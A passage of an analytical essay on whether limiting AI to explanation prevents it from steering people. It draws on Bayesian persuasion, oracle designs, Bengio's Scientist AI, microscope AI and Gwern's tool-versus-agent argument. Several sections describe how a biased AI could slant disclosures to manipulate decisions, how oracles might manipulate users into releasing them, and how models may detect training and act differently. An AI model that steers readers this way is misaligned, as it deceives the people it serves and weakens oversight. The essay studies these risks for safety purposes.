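The same arithmetic applies to the levee. Suppose it fails in one out of ten storms like the one on the way. The town evacuates when the chance of a flood is at least 0.2, so with no further information the mayor stays put. In 100 storms, an AI with a preference for evacuating could issue a warning before all 10 floods and before 40 of the 90 storms that turn out harmless. Ten floods in 50 warnings is a chance of 0.2, so the mayor evacuates in half of all storms. In general, the largest share of storms in which the AI can bring about an evacuation is the starting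 probability divided by the threshold. With the hospital director's threshold of 0.4, it would be a quarter. An AI with a preference for staying could get that outcome more easily, by telling the mayor nothing new.

Conflicting aims don't always lead to slanted information. The judge and the mayor each have two options, and when the number of options is limited, the sender can nearly always steer the reader to some extent, provided the sender knows of a fact that would move the reader toward the choice the sender prefers. There can be less room to steer when the decision is about an amount, such as how much to spend on sandbags. In another of Kamenica and Gentzkow's examples, a lobbyist commissions a study for a politician who sets a policy between 0 and 1. The lobbyist's ideal policy is a weighted average of what is best for society and a fixed target. The lobbyist does best with a study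 that reveals everything if what is best for society has more than half the weight, however extreme the target is, and with no study at all if it has less than half.

### Replacing information with recommendations

The prosecutor never tells the judge what to do, so in that respect he would be obeying the restriction. Kamenica and Gentzkow proved that this makes no difference to what he can achieve. Any policy for giving a reader information can be replaced by one that consists only of recommendations, which the reader always follows, and that leads to the same decisions in the same circumstances.

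The proof is short. Suppose the investigation can produce a dozen different reports, some of which would lead the judge to convict and the rest to acquit. If we replace each report in the first group with the word "convict" and each report in the second with "acquit", the judge learns less than before. But she knows that "convict" appears only when the full report would have led her to convict, so convicting is still her best choice. The same method works for any number of options.

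A ban on recommendations therefore doesn't stop an AI from acting on a preference. If the AI controls when the mayor hears about seepage, it can bring about the same evacuations by saying "the inspectors found seepage" as by saying "evacuate". A regulator who reads only the outputs would see the first as an explanation and the second as a recommendation, though both have the same effect on the town.

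Supporters of the restriction can fairly reply that two messages may lead to the same decision but leave the reader knowing different things. Unlike a mayor told only "evacuate", a mayor told "0.3" can pass the number on to the hospital director, who evacuates only at 0.4 and will disagree. The mayor can also combine it with a new river reading an hour later. Information is therefore more useful than a recommendation when people disagree about the payoffs or the facts are still changing, as long as the sender is honest and tells people what they need. It does not protect them from a sender who is steering. The theorem also assumes perfectly rational readers, and real people may scrutinize a forecast more or less closely than an order.

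### Does the AI have a preference?

A sender who doesn't care what the reader does has no reason to steer. The Alignment Forum's reference entry *Oracle AI* describes an argument that every oracle must have some goal. An oracle has to select the few correct beliefs from many possible ones, and this selection is an optimization process with correct beliefs as its goal. But that goal gives the oracle a preference about whether the mayor evacuates only if the mayor's choice affects which beliefs turn out correct, as with the bottled water.

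An AI's preference may also come from the company that built it. In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025) imagine a medical AI that recommends better treatments when all else is equal but also favors drugs made by its sponsor. They cite concern that developers train language models to push users toward the developers' political views. Researchers have also measured how persuasive chatbots can be. Others hope to train AI that has no stake in its answers, which would remove the motive to steer users.

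An AI that is loyal to its user can still produce a bad result if other people are watching what it says. Mattsson and colleagues describe a defender who is equally likely to be strong or weak, and an attacker who doesn't know which. Without an AI, the attacker's best choice is a minor attack, and the defender's payoff is 2. They then add an AI that knows the defender's strength, can publish proof of it, and shares the defender's goals. When the defender is strong, the AI publishes the proof, the attacker gives up, and the payoff is 3. But the attacker now takes silence as a sign of weakness and launches a major attack, for a payoff of −10. The defender's average payoff is therefore −3.5, compared with 2 without the AI. The defender would be better off if the AI could credibly promise never to publish, but the AI would have a reason to break that promise whenever the defender is strong.

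The AI in this game is loyal, tells only the truth, and does nothing but inform. So the restriction could fail even with a perfectly loyal AI, at least in contests where an opponent can draw conclusions from what the AI leaves unsaid. A town reading about its levee has no such opponent.

### Control over what the reader learns

The prosecutor also depends on being bound by his own investigation. He chooses it before knowing the result, and he can't falsify or hide what it finds. If he could say whatever he liked, the judge would ignore him and acquit everyone. If he always knew the truth and could hide evidence but not forge it, she would read his silence as a sign of innocence and convict only the 30 guilty people. He gets 60 convictions because she has good reason to believe his reports. Kamenica and Gentzkow proved that no other way of communicating would get him more than 60 from a rational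 judge who knows how the investigation works.

A language model is bound in a similar way. Collina and colleagues treat fixing a model's weights and releasing it as a commitment to a rule for conversation. But chatbot users are easier to steer than the judge, because the judge knows the prosecutor's rule and hardly any users know the chatbot's. If the judge wrongly believed that every "guilty" report was correct, the prosecutor could choose an investigation that always reports "guilty" and get all 100 defendants convicted.

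One remedy is a fixed disclosure rule, which sets in advance what the AI must report. Such a rule is easy to get wrong. Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor already follows a strict one, modeled on *Brady v. Maryland*, the Supreme Court decision that requires prosecutors to disclose material evidence favorable to the accused. They say their model also fits medical trials, because researchers must register a trial's design before enrolling anyone. In both cases, someone must report honestly on an investigation they designed themselves. A rule that an AI must state only true things and hide no results would be too weak, because the prosecutor could follow the same rule and still win 60 convictions.

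The reader has to write the rule, and it has to cover which questions the AI investigates. The town could require every levee summary to give the last inspection grade, the river level, and the number of patients who can't easily move, whether those facts favor leaving or staying. These requirements leave the AI little room to steer. They can include only what the town thought of beforehand, so they work best for decisions that come up often. Information from outside the sender's control also helps. If an unexpected witness comes forward, *Brady* requires the prosecutor to disclose what the witness said, even though he would never have looked for it.

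### Readers with other sources

The judge in the example has no source of information besides the prosecutor. A second source would help her, because a "guilty" report leaves her exactly undecided, and Kamenica and Gentzkow note that even a little more information would then be worth having. How much it helps depends on whether the prosecutor expects her to have it.

Suppose she can order a test that clears half of the innocent defendants and never clears a guilty one. If the prosecutor doesn't know about the test, it clears 15 of the 30 innocent people he flagged, and she convicts 45 people instead of 60. If he does know, he can flag 60 innocent people instead of 30. The test clears 30 of them, and she convicts the other 30 along with the 30 guilty, the same result as without the test. When he knows about the test, it helps her only if it clears more than 4/7 of the innocent, because he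 then runs out of innocent people to flag.

This suggests that links to the source documents, like those in *JudgmentLens*, are worth more when readers use them heavily or in ways the AI's developer didn't plan for. If readers can open all forty pages on the levee, the AI can't hide page 31, but it can still rely on nobody reading that far. A mayor's aide who always checks the same three figures gives weaker protection than one who has inspected the levee.

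Adding a rival adviser can work even better. Suppose the courtroom also has a defense lawyer who wants every defendant acquitted and can order any investigation. The defense lawyer gains by revealing more whenever the judge is about to convict on a probability of 0.5, because the innocent half of such defendants then go free. The prosecutor likewise gains by revealing more when the judge is about to acquit someone who might be guilty. Neither has anything left to gain once the judge knows the whole truth, so she makes no mistakes, even though neither wants to help her.

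Gentzkow and Kamenica (2017), in *Competition in Persuasion*, found that competition can lead senders to reveal either more or less. They identified the condition under which competing senders never reveal less than they would by colluding, whatever their preferences. Roughly, each sender must be able to add to whatever the others reveal. Two AIs that have both read the forty pages meet this condition because either can mention what the other left out, but two AIs with access to different records may not. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating* describes settings where adding senders, or giving the reader better outside information, makes senders reveal less and leaves the reader worse off.

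In a laboratory experiment also called *Competition in Persuasion*, Wu and Ye had people play the game with one sender and then with two rivals who took turns revealing information publicly. The single senders used a noisy signal and the receivers followed their suggestions, much as Kamenica and Gentzkow predicted. Two rivals together revealed more than one sender did. This is some evidence that the model describes real people, not only ideal reasoners, though the payoffs were simple and an AI might be much better than the human senders at finding the right noise.

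### Several biased AIs instead of one honest one

Collina and colleagues ask when a user can get good results from several AIs that are all biased. They require that some weighted average of the AIs' goals, with no negative weights, come close to the user's goal. Suppose *Uᵢ(a, y)* is how much the *i*-th AI values action *a* in state of the world *y*, and *u(a, y)* is how much the user values it. Then there must be non-negative weights *wᵢ* and a constant *c* such that Σ*wᵢUᵢ(a, y)* + *c* is within a small error of *u(a, y)* for every action and state.

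In the medical example, the two AIs' biases cancel. A doctor must choose drug A or drug B. One AI values the patient's health plus a bonus of 0.2 if the doctor prescribes A, and the other values the patient's health plus 0.2 if she prescribes B. The average of the two is the patient's health plus 0.1 whichever drug she picks, so it ranks the drugs the same way the doctor does.

Under this condition, Collina and colleagues proved that the doctor does as well as she would with a perfectly aligned AI, provided that such an AI could have led her to the best action. The result holds in every Nash equilibrium, where no developer could do better by changing only its own AI. They proved an approximate version for a user who reports her beliefs truthfully but sometimes makes mistakes in choosing. They also proved that if a user tests all the AIs and then works only with the one that serves her best,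 she does nearly as well as with an aligned AI. This last result needs no further assumption about how the facts are distributed. The test requires many cases, however, so it is practical for a hospital with thousands of patients but not for a mayor who faces one flood in a career.

The biases no longer fully cancel if the doctor can also prescribe nothing, an option with no sponsor. The average bonus is still 0.1 for either drug but 0 for prescribing nothing, so the two AIs together favor medication. Competition then protects her from choosing the wrong drug but not from prescribing one that the patient doesn't need. Chatbot developers could easily share such a bias, for instance if they all profit when users keep coming back.

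Collina and colleagues tested whether the condition is realistic. They had a language model judge 1,000 ethical scenarios using one prompt, which stood in for the human, and then using up to 100 rewordings of it, which stood in for imperfectly aligned AIs. The best weighted average of the AIs matched the "human" substantially better than any single AI did. They found the same with movie ratings and with real people's answers to opinion surveys. The survey result is more convincing because rewordings of one prompt naturally differ from it in different directions, while AIs from companies with the same business model may all err in the same direction.

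In an older proposal called debate, which also relies on rivalry, two AIs argue about a claim and a human judge picks the winner. The hope is that refuting a lie is easier than telling one. Debate requires more of the judge than the courtroom model does, because she has to tell good arguments from bad ones, not just update on evidence she can trust.

### Oracles designed not to steer

In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) expected most oracles to have a motive to manipulate their users through the content of their answers. They proposed two oracle designs that would give useful answers without manipulating anyone into releasing the oracle.

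The counterfactual oracle chooses its answer as if nobody would read it. A separate mechanism occasionally erases an answer before anyone sees it, and the developers score the oracle only on those occasions, by comparing the erased answer with what happened. An unread answer can't influence anything, so the oracle can score well only by predicting what happens when nobody reads its answer. If asked about the bottled water, it would forecast whether the shops run out when the town hears no forecast, which removes the panic-buying loop. It would also estimate how many people will drown if the town gets no warning, which is what the mayor needs to know.

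One drawback of the design is that when the mechanism erases a flood warning, the town goes without it. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a variant in which the erasures happen only in the imagined world that the AI uses for planning, so users always get their answer. Both versions suit forecasts, because developers can later compare the answer with what happened. A summary of a forty-page document or an explanation of why soaked ground makes rivers rise faster has no later outcome to check it against. The design therefore protects against steering through forecasts, which some supporters of the restriction hesitate to allow, but does little about steering through the summaries and explanations that all of them accept.

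The low-bandwidth oracle limits how much information an answer can contain. An AI that can only pick one of four listed options cannot include flattery, threats or an argument for connecting it to the internet. This protects well against manipulation through eloquence, but it wouldn't have stopped the prosecutor, whose reports each contained one of two possible words.

Limiting how much an AI can say also conflicts with restricting it to explanation. Explaining and tutoring take a lot of text, often over many exchanges in which the AI can adjust to the reader, whereas a recommendation to evacuate or stay takes a single bit. If its council fixed the payoffs beforehand, a town that feared a persuasive AI more than a mistaken one might reasonably allow the one-word recommendation and forbid the long explanation.

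## The alternative of training an AI with no stake in its answers

A rule that a chatbot may explain but never recommend does not change any aims it picked up in training. Some researchers therefore argue that a limited role isn't enough, and that developers should train an AI to have no preference about the effects of its answers.

The most developed plan of this kind is Yoshua Bengio's Scientist AI. Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, launched the nonprofit LawZero in June 2025 to build it (Booth, 2025, *Most-Cited Computer Expert Wants to Make AI More Trustworthy*). LawZero divides agency into a system's means of affecting the world, its pursuit of goals, and its intelligence. Limiting AI to explaining and summarizing reduces only its means of affecting the world. LawZero wants to reduce its pursuit of goals as well, without limiting its intelligence.

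*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) traces unwanted goals to two stages of ordinary training. A language model first learns to imitate human writing, and may pick up human drives such as self-preservation. Developers then train it on people's ratings, which rewards it for its effects on readers.

The 2025 proposal by Bengio and colleagues described an alternative without equations. One component would generate theories to explain the data, and another would use those theories to answer questions. The 2026 paper focuses on a *Predictor*, a network that takes a question and returns a probability, and tries to prove that training is unlikely to make the network dangerous.

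### Learning from what people wrote without taking it as fact

The design starts with the Predictor's training data, where only direct measurements, the outputs of programs and proven statements go in as facts. Other statements are recorded as claims that someone made, a step Bengio and colleagues call *contextualization*. If a county inspector has written that a levee is sound, the data would contain something like "the county inspector wrote on 3 March that the levee is sound", which is true even if the levee is unsound.

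The Predictor then has to explain why the inspector wrote the sentence. The possible explanations must always include that the claim is true, and another might be that he wrote it without inspecting the levee. The Predictor's conclusions about the levee also have to fit the gauge readings, the repair bills and the neighbors' complaints about wet basements. Unlike an ordinary language model, which learns what people tend to write about levees, the Predictor should learn the facts about levees that explain why people write it.

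An opinion such as "Torture is wrong" likewise becomes a record that somebody said it, and Bengio and colleagues do not promise that the Predictor would find the moral truth. The Predictor could estimate how many residents think a flood that catches them unprepared is five times as bad as an evacuation, but the mayor couldn't rely on it to determine whether they are right.

Nobody has yet shown how to do the labeling. Bengio and colleagues specify contextualization "solely at the level of requirements" and give no finished algorithm. This gap is serious because the rest of the argument depends on the labeling and the line between a fact and a claim is often unclear. A river level is a measurement if it comes straight from a working gauge, but it is somebody's claim if a clerk typed it in. The rule of treating doubtful cases as claims is sensible, but there is so much text that software would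 have to apply it. If that software were an ordinary language model, its mistakes could enter the data as facts.

### Training towards Bayesian probabilities

Developers would next train the Predictor towards the probabilities that Bayes's rule gives when applied to a broad prior and the fixed set of records. The training objective reaches its best value only when every answer matches those probabilities. Nobody can compute them directly, so the training works largely by penalizing answers that contradict one another.

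For example, suppose the Predictor puts the chance of seepage under the levee at 0.4, the chance of a flood with seepage at 0.6, and the chance of a flood without it at 0.1. Its chance of a flood should then be

0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.3

If the Predictor answers 0.2 when someone asks directly about the flood, at least one of its four numbers is wrong, and training should make them consistent. A second component, the Explainer, proposes intermediate statements such as "there is seepage", and the Predictor assigns each one a probability. People can read these statements as the grounds for the answer. Because the probabilities are used to calculate the answer, they are harder to make up afterwards than an ordinary model's account of its reasoning.

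Bengio and colleagues call such a Predictor honest, meaning that its answers depend on its prior, its data and its computing power, and not on what the answers will cause. An honest answer can still be wrong. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) draws a related distinction between truthfulness, saying what is true, and honesty, saying what one believes. Developers can reward true answers only about things they can observe, so rewarding truth doesn't guarantee honesty about the inside of a levee. Bengio and colleagues say their design only partly solves this problem, since a network could hold beliefs it cannot express as statements.

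The Bayesian target addresses the prosecutor's method of persuasion. He won his extra convictions by issuing the same report for guilty people and some innocent people. If the data distinguished the two groups, training would penalize a Predictor that gave both the same probability of guilt. However, whoever chooses which questions to ask the Predictor and which answers to show the mayor can still steer her, even if the Predictor does not.

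Current models already meet part of the consistency standard. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) gave seven of them short sets of records, such as inspection logs and the track records of news sources. He asked for each piece of a calculation like the one above in a separate conversation, so that the model couldn't see its other answers. GPT-6.1 Sol's direct answers differed by an average of 1.5 percentage points from the totals its pieces implied, and Claude Opus 5.5's by 1.9. Three other models, Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro, had substantial inconsistencies that remained when Potash reworded the questions.

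In all seven models, the more inconsistent answers tended to be further from the truth. This supports penalizing inconsistency, and it gives users a way to spot doubtful answers without knowing the right ones. But none of these models is a Scientist AI, and consistency doesn't show that a model has no stake in the outcome, because a model that lies carefully would also be consistent.

### Keeping the effects of answers out of training

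The safety argument depends most on *consequence-invariant* training, in which developers may not reward the Predictor, penalize it, or choose between versions of it because of what happened after people read its answers. If the mayor reads a forecast and evacuates the town, a later model may learn about the evacuation from an ordinary record, but developers may not use the evacuation to judge the current model.

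The Predictor may still forecast the effects of its own answers. It could estimate how likely the mayor is to evacuate after hearing "0.3", as it could for any other event, but training doesn't reward it for making the evacuation more or less likely.

Bengio and colleagues illustrate the formal version with a marker that moves one step left or right at each turn. The chance of a move to the right equals whatever chance the Predictor outputs, as long as that is between a quarter and three-quarters. The Predictor could therefore steer the marker towards +10 while being perfectly accurate, by outputting a high chance of moving right at both +3 and −3. A consequence-invariant Predictor cannot do this, because left and right are interchangeable in the example, so any bias to the right at +3 requires an equal bias to the left at −3.

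Such a Predictor could still push the marker towards zero, since that pattern is symmetric. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that a half-trained network will make lopsided errors. They therefore require the training process to be invariant, but not every network it produces along the way. Outsiders would find it hard to verify that invariance by questioning the finished system.

Some forecasts are self-fulfilling, and sometimes any of several different forecasts would come true if the AI gave it. The 2025 proposal would have the AI predict as if it did not exist or had no effect on the world. In the 2026 design, ordinary program code around the Predictor chooses between such forecasts by an explicit rule, such as preferring the one that leads to less harm. People can read this rule, but they still have to decide what counts as less harm.

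### Withholding risky answers

The same code contains a guardrail. Before releasing an answer, it uses the Predictor to estimate how likely a particular harm is with and without the release. If releasing the answer would raise the odds of harm by a set factor or more, the system returns no prediction. Suppose someone asks where a small explosive charge would breach the levee, and answering would raise the chance of an attack from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. That is roughly a tenfold increase in the odds, so a guardrail set to block answers that at least double the odds would withhold this one.

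People have to define the harm the guardrail checks for, which Bengio and colleagues call a very difficult question and do not settle. They also warn that small risks can add up. If each of 100 answers raised the odds of a disaster by 5%, the guardrail would release them all, and together they would multiply the odds by about 130. A system would therefore need a limit on total risk as well as on the risk of each answer. The guardrail also treats withholding an answer as the cautious choice, but this can be dangerous when, for example, a river is rising and the mayor needs a forecast.

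### The safety bound and its assumptions

The paper's main theorem limits the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor, meaning one that would raise the odds of the named harm above a set level even with the guardrail in place. Before training, a network's settings are random. If all the networks that could arise this way were sorted into groups with similar scores on the training objective, *R* would be the largest share of dangerous networks in any group. *C* is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share within a group. Under the theorem, the chance of getting a dangerous Predictor is at most *C* × *R*. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were a thousand, the chance would be at most one in a million.

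The proof takes only a few lines, because the overall dangerous share can't be larger than the share in the worst group. Showing that *R* is tiny and *C* is modest is harder, and Bengio and colleagues argue for both claims but don't prove them.

They argue that *R* is tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. In their example, the Predictor guards a mental-health chatbot. For the chatbot to severely harm 100 healthy users over 100 risky turns each, the Predictor would have to wrongly approve 10,000 responses. If 1% of Predictors would make any given error, and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 10 to the power of −20,000.

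Bengio and colleagues say that these numbers are only illustrative and that the theorem does not assume independence. But without independence, the share of dangerous Predictors could be far larger. A network that had learned one bad rule, such as treating anything phrased as therapy as harmless, might make all 10,000 errors at once. If one Predictor in a hundred had learned that rule, about one in a hundred would be dangerous. Bengio and colleagues expect broad errors to hurt a network's training score, so further training should remove them. That is plausible, but *R* is the share of dangerous Predictors in the worst group, and that group can be one with poor training scores.

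The argument for a modest *C* is that nothing in the training pushes towards dangerous Predictors, so training could favor them only by accident. That is a good reason to prefer this training to rewarding a model for its readers' reactions, but it doesn't establish how large *C* is. Nobody can directly compute *C* or *R* in practice. Researchers could search for dangerous networks with similar training scores. Finding many would refute the claim that *R* is small, though the claim could still be false if they found none.

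A simpler result in the paper needs no assumption about *C*. With enough computing power, the Predictor approaches the Bayesian probabilities, so it becomes safe if a system using those probabilities behind the guardrail would be safe. However, this result doesn't cover how dangerous the Predictor might be before it gets close to them.

### What the safety case leaves out

The theorem covers only harm that comes from hidden goals in the Predictor. It doesn't cover mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, so a Predictor could have no stake in its answers and still give the mayor a bad forecast. The theorem also measures danger by the Bayesian probabilities, which may miss a hazard that doesn't appear in the records.

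The theorem also doesn't cover misuse. Bengio told Fortune (2026) that even a safe method could be misused "in the wrong hands for political reasons", which is partly why LawZero has recruited a prominent board. In an April 2026 interview with Rob Wiblin of the 80,000 Hours podcast, he said that people using AI to seize power was probably a more likely catastrophe than losing control of AI. He had come to this view because he now saw a way to avoid losing control.

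The safety case also doesn't cover agents built with the Predictor. As Bengio explained to Wiblin, developers could build one by asking the Predictor how likely each available action is to achieve a user's goal while remaining safe, then carrying out the best one. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) says that its researchers are already working on such extensions. Bengio believes that these agents could have similar safety guarantees, but the paper doesn't provide them. It also warns that training the Predictor on the results of its actions would bring back the pressure that the design is meant to remove.

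### Will it arrive in time?

The 2026 paper reports no experiments with a trained Predictor. LawZero plans to train small models from scratch and compare them with ordinary models of the same size trained on the same data. It also plans to retrain existing open models to behave more like a Scientist AI, which would be quicker but would lose the mathematical guarantees.

One experiment by LawZero's researchers does support their worry about ordinary models. They disturbed the internal activity of models with 8 to 32 billion parameters during one sentence of a text, then asked the models which sentence it was. The models often answered with perfect accuracy. Developers sometimes use similar disturbances in training, so a model might be able to tell when it is being trained and behave differently then.

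Critics cited in Wiblin's interview say the Scientist AI may arrive too late to matter, because leading AI systems are improving quickly and are expensive to match. By the time of the interview, LawZero had raised about $35 million, but a full-scale version would cost billions. Bengio replied that the stakes justify trying several approaches, even if none is guaranteed to work. That is a good reason to fund the research, but a town can't rely on the Scientist AI when planning its flood response.

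Bengio also hopes the Predictor can be useful early, as a monitor for other companies' agents. Monitoring those agents would require less than fully replacing them, but the Predictor would still have to understand what their actions will do. If the agents improve much faster than the Predictor, its predictions will be least reliable for the actions that most need checking.

Bengio also claimed that a Scientist AI might be more capable than its competitors. Wiblin doubted this because companies would then have a reason to build one. Bengio answered that he had not yet published the mathematics and that the companies were focused on short-term competition. *Some Thoughts on Bengio’s Scientist AI* predicts that the system would run into the same alignment failures as agents. It also questions how an AI could predict the world without being able to model itself. The 2026 design avoids this problem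 by having the Predictor model the effects of its own answers.

### A wider role than the restriction allows

The Scientist AI proposal and the restriction would allow an AI to do quite different things. The Predictor outputs only probabilities, which are judgments of fact, and the strictest supporters of the restriction would forbid them. Bengio and colleagues are also willing to let the Predictor block other systems' actions, because they expect its training to have removed any motive to abuse that power. Supporters of the restriction make no assumption about an AI's motives, so they have to be much more careful about which roles they give it.

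On the other hand, the restriction allows an AI to summarize forty pages on the levee, which the Predictor isn't designed to do. Another program or a person would have to write the summary, but the Predictor could help check it. The town could ask how likely the mayor would be to change her decision if she read the full report. A high probability would suggest that the summary had left out something important, such as the ventilator patients on page 31. This would be more useful than spot checks, but it would break a rule against AI forecasts.

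A town could combine both ideas by using a disinterested Predictor and still not letting it recommend anything. The two protections fail in different ways, since training may leave behind a goal that nobody detects, while limiting the AI's role doesn't prevent slanted information.

### Microscope AI

People can also avoid being steered by an AI's answers by learning from it without asking it questions. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (Evan Hubinger, 2019) describes one way to do this. Developers would train a network to predict data, and people would then examine its internal workings to find out what it had learned. Olah, who at the time led a team at OpenAI studying the insides of neural networks, called this *microscope AI*. He compared a tool AI or oracle AI to Google Translate, and a microscope AI to an interface to all the knowledge of language hidden inside it.

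For example, engineers could train a network to predict levee failures from old records of soil and rainfall. If they found that its predictions depended on how quickly the water fell after a flood, they could test that idea on real levees without having to trust any sentence written by the AI.

Chess offers the best test so far. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned to play better than any human by playing against itself. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found many human chess concepts in AlphaZero's network, though the program had never seen a human game. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) then looked for concepts humans did not have and tried to teach them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

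The researchers treated a concept as a direction in the network's internal activity. To find one, they compared the sequence of moves AlphaZero preferred in a position with worse sequences it had considered, and looked for a direction that separated the two. They kept only the concepts that a weaker version of AlphaZero did not already know and could learn from examples, which eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. They dropped 27.1% of the remainder because those concepts did not fit AlphaZero's games consistently better than human games.

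Each grandmaster first solved puzzles based on three or four of the concepts, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
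| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2. Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept because it had so few participants. The puzzles also varied in difficulty, and the grandmasters may have done better partly because the first set taught them to look for strange moves. All four received the same kind of lesson, so the gains could have come from learning particular concepts, from learning what AlphaZero's puzzles are like, or from both.

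The study also only partly used AlphaZero as a microscope. The researchers used the network's internals to choose the examples, but the grandmasters learned from AlphaZero's moves, which are its output. They gained better intuition rather than reasons that someone else could check. Schut and colleagues found the concepts hard to put into words, and one grandmaster called an idea useful but "not natural". This is fine in chess, where a strong engine can test each new intuition, but a mayor has no comparable way to test intuitions about floods.

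Language models are harder to study than a chess program because they deal with far more than one game. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has written that people are right to be concerned that developers don't understand how their AI systems work. In another interview with Wiblin, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda said that sparse autoencoders, a method for breaking a network's activity into understandable parts, had been the field's biggest bet and had not lived up to early expectations.

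Olah expected networks to become easier to interpret as they approached human ability, because their concepts would become clearer, and then harder as those concepts became alien. He also thought microscopes were unlikely to compete with agents. In Hubinger's account, developers might be able to rely on microscopes for some time if they had very good tools for reading networks and the leading AI group was far ahead of the next.

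## The objection that the restriction costs too much to last

Olah's doubt about whether microscopes could compete applies to the restriction too. A safe way of using AI does little good if the companies that adopt it lose their customers to companies that don't. Gwern gives the fullest version of this argument in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. He expects agents to beat tool AIs because agents will earn more and become more intelligent.

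### The cost of waiting for a person

Gwern's economic argument starts from Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering that speeding up one step of a process helps less and less as the other steps come to take up most of the time. In his example, a person accounts for half the time a stock-trading program takes to make each decision. Faster software can then at most double the speed of those decisions, so a competitor has a strong reason to leave the person out.

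Requiring a human decision also puts a company at a greater disadvantage as the AI gets faster. Suppose an insurer's software takes 50 minutes to go through a claim, and an employee then takes 10 minutes to decide it. Removing the employee would save a sixth of the time. If the software becomes 100 times faster, it needs half a minute, and the employee accounts for 95% of the remaining 10.5 minutes. A rival using the same software without the employee would then handle each claim 21 times as fast.

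Someone claiming for a ruined kitchen will hardly notice the ten minutes an employee takes to judge the claim, and the insurer can hire more employees to work in parallel. Its main cost is their wages, perhaps $10 on a claim of $20,000. The pressure to remove people is much stronger where each decision is worth very little, or where a short delay spoils it, as in trading.

Gwern also argues that people eventually stop adding anything. In "advanced chess", a person and a program play as a team. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, people mostly picked among moves that programs suggested. From about 2007, teams increasingly lost because of human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. Chess is an unusually clear case, because thousands of games show who judges better.

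His last economic point is that customers want results. He writes that drivers use Google Maps because they want to be at their destination, not because they want good directions. That is true of driving, but students who hire tutors and voters who read about a referendum want the understanding itself, so an AI that only explains can compete well for them.

### Choosing what to compute and observe

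The argument about intelligence begins with a short proof. An agent can always choose to only answer questions, so it can do at least as well as a tool once it has enough experience to learn when acting doesn't help. It can do better whenever acting does help.

Some of the actions Gwern has in mind take place inside the computer, such as spending more of a network's effort on the difficult parts of a question or choosing which examples to train on. Others involve the outside world. Suppose engineers want to find, to the nearest centimeter over a ten-meter range, the water level at which a model levee starts to leak. An AI that picks the levels to test can start in the middle and discard half the range each time. Ten tests are enough, because halving 1,000 possibilities ten times leaves fewer than one. An AI that has to learn from randomly chosen levels would need on the order of a thousand.

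Gwern's best-known example is AlphaGo, which first learned to predict the moves in human games. It became superhuman by playing against itself, which let it explore positions that no human game contained.

This objection is weaker against the restriction than against tool AI in the strict sense. The restriction limits what people use a model for, so developers could still train a model by trial and error and offer it to the public only as an explainer. But a company that trains its explainer as an agent to keep up with competitors may give it aims that the restriction can't remove. The engineers could also run the levee tests themselves, but if the model told them to "try five meters next", that would be a recommendation, and the rule would need an exception for it. The objection is stronger against Bengio's Scientist AI, because his design forbids training the Predictor on the results of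 its own actions.

Another reply to Gwern is that companies will build agents, but that agency supplies little of a model's intelligence. On this view, a model gets nearly all its ability from learning to predict a huge, fixed collection of text, and a much smaller amount of further training turns it into an assistant or an agent. If this is right, people who gave up agents would lose convenience and speed but few ideas.

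This described the chatbots of 2022 and 2023 well, but it is less accurate now. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarizing a report in MIT Technology Review, attributes recent gains in coding and mathematics to reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and gets a reward for success. This method is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction. So Gwern's argument about intelligence has held up best for work whose results a computer can check.

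### Agents at work

He was right that companies would build agents. They did so because users want agents and investors are excited about them, according to *Aren’t AIs just tools?*, a page in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book on the danger of superhuman AI.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures progress by a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. In March 2025 the longest time horizon was about an hour. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on a new and harder set of tasks, doubling about every 3.6 months. The growth rate is more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler,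 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time always changed by less than 10%, but that plausible errors in the human completion times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

Real jobs are harder for agents than these tests. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* acknowledges that its tasks are "cleaner" than most paid work, which involves other people and has no automatic score. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's trend with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated time horizons were 33 times as long as the one OpenAI measured in its own work and 41 times as long as Google's.

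Even so, the companies are paying a great deal for agents. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI's finding that agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without human help, but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running trained models). Some researchers used up to $23,000 worth of agent computing in a day. A company that obeyed the restriction would have to give up these agents, because an agent that writes and runs code is making decisions and carrying them out.

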